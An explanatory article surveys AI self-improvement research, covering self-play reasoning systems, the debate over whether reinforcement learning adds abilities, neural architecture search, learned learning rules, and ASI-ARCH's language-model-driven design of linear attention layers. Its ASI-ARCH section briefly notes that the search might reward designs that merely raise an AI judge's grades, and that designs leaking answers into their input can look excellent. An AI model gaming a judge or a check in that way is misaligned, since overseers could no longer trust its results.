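| System | Checker | Model | Average before and after | Where the gains stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero | Python | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 → 50.4 | Still rising after 200 steps on tests like the training problems |
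| R-Zero | Majority vote | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 → 49.1 | After three rounds, and after two in the J-Zero team's runs |
| SPIRAL | Rules of the games | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 → 44.5 | Training ended at 400 steps, a limit the team chose from earlier signs of convergence |
| J-Zero | A Judge that also trains | Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.9 → 54.4 | Still rising in round ten, when training ended |

### Why the gains stop

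If R-Zero keeps running, its scores eventually fall. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round, while one with 4 billion improved for three. Errors in the voted answers are probably part of the reason. VentureBeat reports that 79% of these answers were correct in the first round and that the share fell as the questions got harder. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because the rules determine the winner, however difficult the position.

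Voting works when attempts go wrong in different ways. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right and the wrong answers differ, the right answer will usually win. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a misunderstanding leads seven attempts out of ten to the same wrong answer, that answer becomes the label, and training makes it more common. Chen and colleagues call this kind of failure a self-confirming loop. Across the papers they surveyed, self-improvement was strongest where the training signal came from a formal checker and weakest where it came from the model's own evaluations.

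The proposer can also go wrong. R-Zero rewards its Challenger most when the solver's answers split evenly, which happens with hard questions but also with badly worded ones. For example, "Ann gives Tom some of her six apples. How many does she have left?" might split the answers evenly but teach the solver nothing. Discarding questions with too little or too much agreement helps. When Huang and colleagues turned off this filter, the average score on general reasoning tests dropped from 31.2 to 26.7, barely above the untrained model's 26.3.

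A proposer may also settle on one kind of problem. In a Stanford student project, the *CS224R Final Report*, a proposer for a number puzzle converged on a single hard level. The solver got worse during training and averaged 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training on a fixed set of puzzles. Problems can also be too hard for the solver to learn from. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) explains this difficulty, which researchers call the zero-reward barrier. If the solver succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts has less than a 1% chance of including a success.

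Most remedies bring in information from outside the loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer a few human-written examples and mixes human-written problems into the training. *Dr. Zero* (2026) connects both roles to a search engine, so that questions and answers depend on documents the model didn't write. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) applies a similar idea to pretraining, where the model writes additional text based on a fixed collection of human documents.

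Mathematics allows a stricter solution. In Minimo, an earlier system that Zhao and colleagues describe, one agent proposes conjectures and another proves them in a formal language. A proof assistant rejects invalid proofs, however persuasive they sound. But it doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving, so the proposer may still produce mostly true but trivial conjectures.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

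If self-play mostly draws out what a base model already knows, the base model limits what self-play can achieve. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of reinforcement learning in general, and the debate centers on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Here are made-up results for two problems, before and after training.

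| | Success on A | Success on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 | Average pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 51.0% | 96.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The trained model does much better than the base model when each gets one attempt. With eight attempts, the base model is slightly ahead. With 256, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model never solves B.

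*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems than their base models at k = 1 but fewer when k was large. The trained models' correct solutions were mostly ones that the base models could already produce. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable and can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, did add new abilities. Andrew Zhao and Gao Huang worked on both this paper and Absolute Zero, so the criticism came partly from researchers developing the method.

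One reply is that the measure counts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. The trained model then stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at large k. One weakness of the study is that it relied on another language model to check the reasoning.

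Others argue that most training runs are too short or use the wrong problems. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test that used invented functions for transforming text. A model first learned each function separately. After reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, it could handle longer chains, but training it to imitate correct solutions did not give it this ability. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

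The two sides may disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A base model that finds a solution once in a thousand attempts can technically solve the problem, but too rarely to be useful. If training raises that rate to one in ten, the next round can build on the solution, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to suggest moves that only the search had found before. Over many rounds, making rare successes common could amount to adding new abilities. This process can't start from a success rate of zero, though, and more problems end up at zero when training narrows the range of solutions the model tries.

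These experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists what AI runs had produced by then, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with formal proofs. Such results make it unlikely that current training methods are limited to school mathematics. They don't show how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning, because that would require a comparison with base models given a similar number of attempts.

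### Could the weights hold everything that is needed?

The best argument against needing new architectures is that weights can contain procedures as well as facts. The tic-tac-toe network could never take in a larger board, but a language model can read the rules of a new game along with some examples. It may then play reasonably well without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied a simple case by training a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on sequences of inputs and outputs from randomly chosen linear functions. Training used a learning rule that people had specified, and it produced a second learning rule in the weights. Given examples from a function it had never encountered, the network predicted new outputs about as well as least squares, the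 standard statistical method.

So a successor with the same architecture as its predecessor could learn better. That weakens the suggestion that more efficient learning needs a redesign.

The second part of the argument concerns computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out one after another before it produces the next token (a word or part of a word). For example, to find the final order of five different cups after a long list of swaps, one has to apply every swap in turn. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is correct, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for lists of every length without writing down intermediate steps. But a transformer that writes down the new order after each swap only has to make one small change at a time. More generally, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive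 Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that if the number of written steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, an idealized transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

On this view, the architecture is like a processor and the weights are like software. One processor can run many programs, and a chain of successors might similarly improve a great deal by changing only the weights.

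The usual reply is that training may not find a procedure even if the model can represent it. There may exist a set of weights that would make a transformer an excellent scientist, but training only moves from the current weights in directions that the data and rewards favor. If a procedure needs ten correct choices in a row and the model makes each with probability 1 in 10, it will get all ten right on average once in ten billion attempts. Without a reward for partial success, it will in practice never learn the procedure. Training can even remove a useful habit, as in SPIRAL's uncorrected training, where the model could reason at the start but lost the habit of doing so.

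In-context learning also seems to depend heavily on the training data. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) found that transformers chose well among the types of function they had trained on but did poorly on other types. And whatever a model learns in context is lost when the text leaves its input, unless the scaffold saves it or further training puts it into the weights. These arguments are about what is practical, so better data or a better learning rule might still find the right weights. They also explain why a different architecture might help even if the old one could do the job in principle, as the residual network helped in AlphaGo Zero.

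### Experience or a different kind of model

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is close to exhausting what it can learn from human writing, and that imitation can't produce knowledge people don't yet have. They think future agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years instead of in short conversations. The agents' rewards should come from measurable effects in the world, not from a person's guess about whether an action looks good. An agent that helps someone get fitter could learn from heart rate, sleep and steps walked, while the user's feedback determines which of these signals count. Silver and Sutton cite the early success of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated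 100 million more by working with a proof assistant.

Their proposal addresses errors that the proposer and solver share, because real-world results don't depend on a model's misunderstandings. The proposal is less clearly able to keep the speed that made self-play work. An agent that gives fitness advice may wait weeks for a result and still not know whether its advice caused it. Genewein and colleagues think data from simulations and real-world interaction may relieve the shortage of good training text relatively smoothly, but they consider it equally possible that the current paradigm will reach its limits by the end of the decade.

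Yann LeCun, who helped invent convolutional networks, thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, however useful they may be. He argues that text captures little of the world, and that a four-year-old has already taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from reading. He also argues that a system that produces one token at a time will drift away from good answers. If each token had an independent 1% chance of spoiling the answer, only 37% of answers would survive 100 tokens. This second argument has held up less well, because errors aren't independent in a model that checks its work. The solver in Absolute Zero, for example, tried one input after another until the result matched.

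In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposes a system with a world model that predicts the consequences of actions. The model would predict an abstract description of what happens next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. To act, the system would search for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome meets its goals. MuZero already did something similar in games. LeCun wants this approach to work for video and the physical world, and he doesn't expect it to emerge from training a language model on more text. Silver and Sutton also want agents to plan with world models, but they leave the architecture open. If LeCun is right, more self-play won't give a language model the world model it lacks, and a person or a program will have to design one.

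## Automated search over architectures and learning rules

Neural architecture search automatically looks for an architecture within a search space that people have defined. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide it into a search space, a search method that picks designs to try, and an evaluator that measures how good each design is. In the script that tested sizes for the middle layer of the tic-tac-toe network, the search space was a hundred sizes, the method was to try them all, and the evaluator was the share of games lost. Trying everything becomes impractical once a design involves more than a few choices, because each new choice multiplies the number of combinations.

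### A network that designs networks

At Google, Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of others. The first task was to classify the small images in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The controller described an image network one layer at a time, choosing the height and width of the layer's filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers fed into it. The filter choices alone allow 64 versions of each layer, or about 10²⁷ versions of a 15-layer network.

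The program then builds the network, trains it on 45,000 pictures and tests it on 5,000 others. The controller's reward, R, is the accuracy cubed, so 90% earns 0.73 and 95% earns 0.86. Training moves the controller's weights in the direction

(R − b) · Σ ∇ log P(aₜ)

where aₜ is the controller's choice at step t, P(aₜ) is the probability it gave that choice after the earlier ones, and ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises the logarithm fastest. The number b is a running average of earlier results. If b is 0.73 and a new network reaches 95%, all the choices that produced it become more likely. If the network falls below the average, they become less likely.

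The controller had only two layers of 35 units, but evaluating its designs took a lot of computation. Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) and tried 12,800 designs for the picture task. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports a running time of two weeks.

The best design had 39 layers and misclassified 4.47% of the test pictures. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%. The best human-designed network of a similar kind had an error of 3.74%, and a version with a space-saving trick had an error of 3.46%. The system roughly matched the experts with human help. People had also decided where two of the layers should shrink the picture, and they tuned the best design's training settings. Giving the controller more freedom didn't always help. The error was 6.01% when it could also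 choose how far each filter moves between steps, and 5.50% when it couldn't.

In a second experiment, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that some networks apply to each word of a text in turn. The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, compared with 66.0 for the previous best model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, and a value of 62 is as good as guessing among 62 equally likely words. The new cell also beat the LSTM, the most common human-designed cell, and Zoph and Le added it to Google's TensorFlow software for others to use.

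The controller consisted of LSTM cells, so the new cell might have made a better controller, but Zoph and Le kept the original controller. Although it got better at designing networks, which AlphaGo Zero never learned to do, it never designed its own replacement.

### Random search comes close

Zoph and Le compared their controller with random choice, and the controller found better designs. Later projects made weaker comparisons. On the Penn Treebank task, the ENAS paper, which introduced a descendant of the 2016 system that uses less computation, tested one random design, and the DARTS paper tested eight. DARTS blends all the options at each point in the network and uses gradients to shift the blend toward the better ones.

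Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS used. One version tried more than 300 designs and dropped the weak ones early. Another used weight sharing, in which all candidates take their weights from one large network, so the program doesn't have to train each one from scratch. The table lists perplexities on Penn Treebank, including those of two human-designed cells.

| Design | Perplexity (lower is better) |
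| --- | --- |
| LSTM with an improved output layer, designed by people | 54.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing, first run | 55.5 |
| DARTS | 55.7 |
| Standard LSTM with automatically tuned settings | 56.3 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing, second run | 56.5 |
| ENAS, retrained with the DARTS code | 58.6 |

The two runs of the same random search differ by 1.0, more than either differs from DARTS. On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping had an error rate of 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at leading conferences since 2018. None provided everything needed to reproduce the work exactly.

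Random search works well when good designs are common. If one design in a hundred is good, 300 random tries will include at least one good design about 95% of the time. The search space for the recurrent cell had eight steps. Each step took its input from one earlier point and applied one of four standard functions, which allows about 2.6 billion designs. People had already chosen the functions, the number of steps and everything around the cell, and these choices accounted for most of the quality of the result, since a cell made from these parts tends to work reasonably well.

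This result is about search methods, and architecture still matters. In AlphaGo Zero, residual networks added hundreds of Elo points. But random search is unlikely to find an idea like that unless someone has already included it in the search space.

### Larger spaces and smaller building blocks

Some researchers responded by reducing the compute needed for the search, and weight sharing cut it from thousands of GPU-days to one or two. Others widened the search space so that it might contain something new.

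*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolutionary search to look for a better transformer. This kind of search keeps a population of designs, copies a good one with a small random change, tests the copy and discards an old design. The first population consisted of copies of the Transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017. The best design it found added convolutions in two parallel branches near the input of both halves of the network. It improved on the original in English–French, English–Czech and English–German translation, and in one comparison it matched a large Transformer while using 37.6% fewer parameters.

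*Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (So, 2019) reports that the Evolved Transformer's gains were largest in small models, but the field was moving to large ones. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the search at up to $150,000, on 200 of Google's AI chips. It presents a gradient-based search that cost about $1,250 and found a slightly better design in three of four runs. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot it announced in 2020, but the architecture never became the standard design.

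*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes an evolutionary search that used much smaller parts. It built programs from basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different words, was not one of these parts, but a program could assemble it from them. Of random programs as long as a Transformer, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, so the search again had to start with copies of the Transformer. It tried about 25,000 programs and ranked them by how well they predicted text after a fixed amount of training.

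Two changes produced most of the gain. One squares the output of the units in the feed-forward layers, so an output of 3 becomes 9. The other adds a small convolution inside attention, which mixes the numbers for each word with those for the two words before it. With 537 million parameters, Primer needed 4.2 times less compute than the original version of Google's T5 architecture to reach the same quality. It needed half as much compute as a Transformer that already included the best improvements designed by people.

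So and colleagues point out that anyone can inflate such ratios by training the weaker model longer than necessary, so they copied a published training schedule. They did not test any models close in size to the largest of the time. The winning program also contained useless or harmful changes, such as multiplying some values by −1.12, and people ran further experiments to work out which parts to keep. Developers adopted some of the result. Nvidia, for example, used squared units in its Nemotron-4 language models, while many other developers preferred a different, human-designed unit.

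*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) starts its search without a neural network. Each candidate consists of three short programs: Setup sets the initial values, Predict produces an answer, and Learn uses the correct answer to update the stored values. All three start empty, and an evolutionary algorithm fills them from a list of 65 operations, roughly those that people learn by the end of high school. The list excludes derivatives, so the search has no ready-made version of gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network.

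Even for a trivial task, good programs in this space can be as rare as one in 10¹². A single processor core testing 10,000 programs per second would need about three years on average to find one at random. Evolution did much better than random search, finding two-layer neural networks that train themselves by gradient descent. On simple image tasks, it improved on such networks with techniques that researchers already knew, including averaging the weights over time. When training data was scarce, it produced something similar to dropout, a method that randomly disturbs a network during training to stop it from memorizing examples.

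Real and colleagues generated the data for the first of these results with other neural networks, so a neural network was a natural answer. The image tasks are better evidence because they used real photographs, although the photographs were shrunk and the program had to tell only two classes apart. AutoML-Zero showed that evolution can reach the basic ideas of machine learning from very little, but it didn't give practitioners an algorithm they didn't already have.

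A narrower search did. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google searched only for an optimizer, the formula that turns gradients into weight changes. They started from AdamW, a variant of the widely used optimizer Adam, and simplified what evolution produced. The result, Lion, changes each weight by

−η · sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

where g is the current gradient, m is a running average of past gradients and η is the step size. (The full rule also shrinks the weights slightly.) The sign function keeps only the direction, so a weight with a gradient of 0.02 moves as far as one with a gradient of 5. Lion stores one running average per weight, while Adam stores two, which saves memory. Google put it to work in a model that predicts clicks on search ads. Other developers have used it too, but it has not displaced Adam as the default.

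The Evolved Transformer, Primer and Lion each modified a strong human design. AutoML-Zero started from scratch and mostly rediscovered what people already knew. These results are roughly what one would expect if search quickly gets harder as the distance from a working design increases.

### A language model builds the space

By 2026, language models could do some of the work of setting up a search. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose architectures for a new task, read the test results and propose more. After this phase, the model divided its best design into up to 20 slots and wrote up to eight alternatives for each. A conventional evolutionary search then looked for the best combination. Each phase could test at most 160 architectures.

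On 17 tasks, from classifying pictures to predicting the outcome of chess games, the system beat all the published results it was compared with on 11. The language model's own best design had already done so on 10. Its proposals improved quickly and then leveled off, and the evolutionary search often found further gains. On one task, which involves pictures projected onto a sphere, the evolutionary search lowered the error from 45.1% to 38.7%. On two others it didn't help. Most of the published scores come from a single run per task, which is a weakness because Li and Talwalkar's runs varied so much.

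Giving the evolutionary search complete freedom worked badly here too. An early version of the search space had a slot for every operation and up to 10⁹⁰ designs, so Jeong and colleagues had the language model write whole blocks instead. Weaker language models sometimes failed to build a usable space. The process still uses the human knowledge that earlier researchers put into search spaces by hand, but that knowledge now comes from the research literature the model was trained on. ASI-ARCH and similar systems also let language models write the candidate designs throughout the search.

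### Learning rules stored in weights

Lion is a one-line formula, but a learning rule can also be a neural network whose weights determine how another network learns. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) asked whether a program could find alternatives to basic ideas that people had developed over years of research, such as predicting future reward. A rule the program learned only in toy environments also worked on Atari games, though not as well as the best human-designed rules.

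Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published its successor, DiscoRL, in Nature. Each agent chooses actions and also outputs predictions to which people have assigned no meaning. A second network, the meta-network, computes the loss from the agent's outputs and rewards, whereas people wrote AlphaGo Zero's loss by hand. The meta-network's weights start out random, so the loss does too, and the agents learn nothing useful at first.

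DiscoRL improves its meta-network by working out how a small change to the network's weights would have affected the agents' results after learning. In a made-up example, an agent has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and its score is −(w − 1)², which is highest at w = 1. At w = 0, the score rises at a rate of 2. The learning rule multiplies this rate by an adjustable step size s, so after one update the weight is 2s and the score is −(2s − 1)². If s is 0.1, the score is −0.64. The slope of the score with respect to s is 4(1 − 2s), or 3.2, so a larger step would help. Raising s to 0.2 improves the score to −0.36. DiscoRL does the same kind of calculation for all the weights of the meta-network, over many updates and with hundreds of agents in different games.

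DeepMind produced one learning rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train new agents in two other collections of games. It produced a second version, Disco103, from all three collections and tested both rules on games that neither had encountered, including the puzzle game Sokoban. DeepMind reports that the rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several benchmarks and that discovery worked better with more varied games. The agents' unlabeled predictions contained information about upcoming events, such as large rewards. It is less clear how this approach compares with other ways of discovering rules. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2025) reports a severe lack of comparisons between such methods.

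DiscoRL makes it hard to separate tuning weights from designing a method. The program only trains the weights of a meta-network with a fixed design, but those weights are the learning rule for every agent. In the tic-tac-toe player, the weights and the learning rule were separate. A learning rule stored as weights is also hard to read. Real and colleagues preferred symbolic rules, such as equations and short programs, because people can understand them and move them to new settings more easily.

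DiscoRL is still not recursive, because people wrote the procedure that adjusts the meta-network and the discovered rule doesn't change that procedure. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without recursion.

Learned optimizers come closer. These are small networks that take in gradients and output weight changes, as Lion and Adam do. They have weights of their own, which researchers would normally train with Adam. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trained them without it. They started with a population of random optimizers, used those optimizers to update the population's weights, and repeatedly replaced weaker members with copies of stronger ones. Progress was slow at first because the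 optimizers were poor at training anything, including each other, but it sped up as they improved.

In this small domain, the gains feed back into the process that produces them, which is Yudkowsky's condition for strong self-improvement. But the feedback changes only the optimizers' weights. People still chose the shape of the networks, the tasks used to measure them and the rule for replacing weak members. An optimizer can't redesign any of these because it outputs only weight changes.

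*Evolution Transformer* (2024) applies a similar idea to evolutionary search. Its network takes a record of which candidates did well and outputs where to search next. The main version learned by imitating existing search algorithms. The paper also proposes a way to train the network from random weights, using its own search attempts instead.

### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

The computer scientist Jeff Clune made the broadest argument for automating design in a 2019 paper on what he calls AI-generating algorithms. He argued from the history of machine learning that learned solutions eventually replace hand-designed ones once there is enough compute and data. The clearest case is image recognition, where researchers wrote rules by hand for finding edges and textures until neural networks learned better ones from data. Clune expected the same to happen to architectures and learning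 rules. He proposed research on learning the architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which the system learns.

The usual alternative, in his account, is for people to discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then fit them together. Nobody knows how many blocks there are, and each one greatly increases the number of ways to combine them. But evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so at least one search process is known to work.

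DiscoRL supports Clune's prediction about learning rules, and self-play systems such as Absolute Zero fit his third front, since they generate their own problems. The evidence on architecture is weaker, because people designed the transformer and the searches described here changed it only in small ways. Evolution shows that search can succeed, but it had billions of years and a whole planet of organisms, so it doesn't show that anyone has enough computing power to do the same. AutoML-Zero, the search with the least human design, needed days of computing on hundreds of processors to reach ideas that were decades old.

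It is also unclear how far the historical pattern extends. When networks began to learn their own features, people moved on to designing architectures. When programs began to search for architectures, people designed the search spaces, and for DiscoRL they designed the meta-network and chose the games. Each step gave people a higher-level design job. Clune's argument requires this pattern to stop eventually, either because the remaining human work becomes trivial or because the system takes it over. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune treats AI-generating algorithms and self-improving AI as the same thing, and he has co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to build it.

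## Language models that write and test new architectures

A language model can write a new architecture as a program, so nobody has to list the options in advance. Suppose someone gives a coding model the file for the tic-tac-toe network and asks for a better player. The script that tried a hundred sizes for the middle layer could only pick one of them. The coding model could replace the layers with convolutions and give each square one output. The new network would then accept a sixteen-square board, which changing the size of the middle layer could not achieve.

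AutoML-Zero also searched among programs, but it changed them at random. A language model has learned from a great deal of working code and many machine learning papers, so much of what it writes resembles something that works. This makes it practical to search a far larger space, but the limits of that space are harder to identify than in Zoph and Le's system, where anyone could read the list of filter sizes. When a language model writes the designs, the search covers whatever the model tends to write, except what its instructions forbid or the tests reject.

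Language models often design networks under instructions that restrict them heavily. In *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), a language model proposes several distinct designs at a time and can refine the current network, try something different or remove parts. But people fix the task, the evaluator and the metric, and set hard limits on such things as the number of parameters and the form of the inputs and outputs.

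Writing code also introduces the risk of bugs. A bad choice from a menu produces a network that learns poorly, but a bug may produce one that crashes, or one that seems excellent because the answers have leaked into its input.

### How ASI-ARCH runs an experiment

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that ran 1,773 such experiments on one kind of layer, which does the job of attention. In a transformer, attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, which requires about 2.1 million comparisons for a text of 2,048 tokens and about 8.4 million for one twice as long. Linear attention avoids this growth by keeping a fixed-size memory that it updates after each token.

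The search started from DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention. Linear attention has a memory that works like a table, returning a value for each key. If the memory currently returns 3 for some key and the new value is 5, plain linear attention adds the two and returns 8. DeltaNet instead uses the delta rule, which corrects the old entry by moving it part of the way from 3 toward 5.

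Each experiment starts with a parent design from the ten highest-scoring designs, plus four others ranked 11 to 50. The program adds three relevant notes from a collection of about 150, which the team extracted from some 100 papers on linear attention. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, then propose a new layer, writing the motivation and the complete code in one pass. The team combined these steps because a separate programmer working only from a description may not produce the intended design.

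The models are instructed to make bold changes, not just tweaks, but they can change only this one layer. They must keep its width, its number of heads, its inputs and outputs, and the class name DeltaNet in the code. The amount of computation must grow more slowly than the square of the text length. The number of layers, the training data and the optimizer also stay the same.

Before training, the program finds the five earlier motivations most similar to the new one and uses a language model to check whether the proposal is really different. It also checks for faulty code, excessive computation and mistakes in masking, the step that hides later tokens from the network. The network learns by predicting the next token, so if a layer lets later tokens through, the network can copy the answer instead of predicting it.

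The program then trains a small network with the new layer, about 20 million parameters, on a billion tokens. If the run crashes, a language model reads the error log and repairs the code. A monitor stops any run that trains at less than half the speed of the baseline. The program also throws out any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a large improvement probably comes from leaked answers. The cutoff seems reasonable, since the lowest loss among the designs the search finally kept was about 6% below DeltaNet's, but it would also discard a real improvement of more than 10%.

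After a new design is trained, o3 compares its results with those of its parent and of other designs from the same parent. When two designs differ in only a few parts, the comparison gives a rough idea of what each part contributed, without a separate experiment. The database stores this analysis for later rounds. The program also uses the weaknesses o3 found as a search query to pick the next notes. It keeps the pool of 50 leading designs fixed for the first 200 experiments, so that the search doesn't settle on early favorites, and then updates it every 50 experiments.

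People wrote all of this machinery, and it greatly affects how often the language model produces a valid design. Xu and colleagues compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose tool for evolving code, giving both the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-ARCH produced a valid design in 37.4% of its attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%.

### Why a language model supplies a third of the score

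The program ranks designs by this formula:

Fitness = ⅓ · [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + J]

Δloss and Δbenchmark are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and average benchmark score. The function σ maps each to the range from 0 to 1, so that one extreme result can't dominate the total. J is based on a grade s from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns to the design, rescaled as (s − 1)/9. DeltaNet counts as a 5 on the grading scale, and Gated DeltaNet, a later human design whose memory can also fade, counts as a 10.

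Suppose a design's loss term is 0.70, its benchmark term is 0.60 and the judge grades it 7. J is then 0.67 and the fitness is 0.66. A grade of 9 would raise the fitness to 0.73. Getting the same gain from the benchmark term alone would require raising it from 0.60 to 0.82.

Xu and colleagues added the judge because loss and benchmarks don't show whether a design is simple, efficient, elegant or new. A search that used only those two numbers might add more and more complicated code for tiny gains. After about 900 experiments, the leading designs were so far ahead of DeltaNet that σ turned further gains into very small changes in the score, so the judge's grade mattered more. The team intended this, to encourage more refined and varied designs.

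The judge's grades rose throughout the run. The grades alone can't show whether the designs improved in ways that the benchmarks miss or the search selected for features that raise grades without making the designs better.

### From 1,773 designs to five

Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 (76%) beat DeltaNet on both the measurements and the judge's grade, so this first test was easy to pass. The team retrained about 150 of them with 340 million parameters and kept 105, all of which beat both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet at that size. Some of the 105 share a name and are close variants. The team then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The small experiments took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or less than six each, and the whole project took about 20,000.

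The small experiments were poor predictors of how designs would rank at a larger size. HyenaMAFR had the best benchmark average at 20 million parameters, 40.7, but its 43.4 at 340 million was ordinary for this group. OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter had the best average at 340 million, 44.6, but an unremarkable 37.0 in the small test. Chance explains part of the mismatch. The small test used 500 questions per benchmark, and the choice of questions alone gives an average over seven such benchmarks a standard error of about 0.8 points. Gated DeltaNet's lead over DeltaNet in that test was smaller than this error, at less than half a point.

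The table gives the results at 1.3 billion parameters. The search used the eight development tests from the beginning, and the team added the six new tests only at this stage.

| Model | Development tests | New tests | All 14 tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
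| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | 16.65 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 | 16.05 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 | 16.18 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 | 16.26 |

The best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34, so Xu and colleagues describe FusionGatedFIRNet's gain as nearly three times as large. However, FusionGatedFIRNet was the best of five finalists, and the highest of five scores usually includes some luck. The five finalists averaged 0.56 points above DeltaNet.

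The gains were also smaller on the new tests. The five designs averaged 0.77 points above DeltaNet on the development tests but 0.29 on the new ones, and FusionGatedFIRNet's lead fell from 1.52 points to 0.25. The remaining gain is fair evidence, as Xu and colleagues argue, that the search didn't just overfit its own benchmarks, but the drop suggests that some of the improvement was specific to those benchmarks.

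The result for Gated DeltaNet makes it hard to trust differences of this size. The model was designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, and at 340 million parameters it scored 0.94 points higher on a similar set of tests, but at 1.3 billion it scored 0.58 points lower. Most of the shortfall came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which it scored 6.6 points lower, although its perplexity was slightly better than DeltaNet's. Since one test can account for most of a gap like this, a lead of 0.97 could also depend on a few lucky results. The result also raises doubts about the judge, because its grading scale treats Gated DeltaNet as a perfect 10.

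Perplexity is better evidence for the new designs because it averages over every word of a long text. All five finalists beat all three human designs on the Wikipedia text, although HierGateNet's margin was only 0.01. FusionGatedFIRNet's perplexity was 7% lower than DeltaNet's. So at least some of these layers probably learn more from the same number of tokens.

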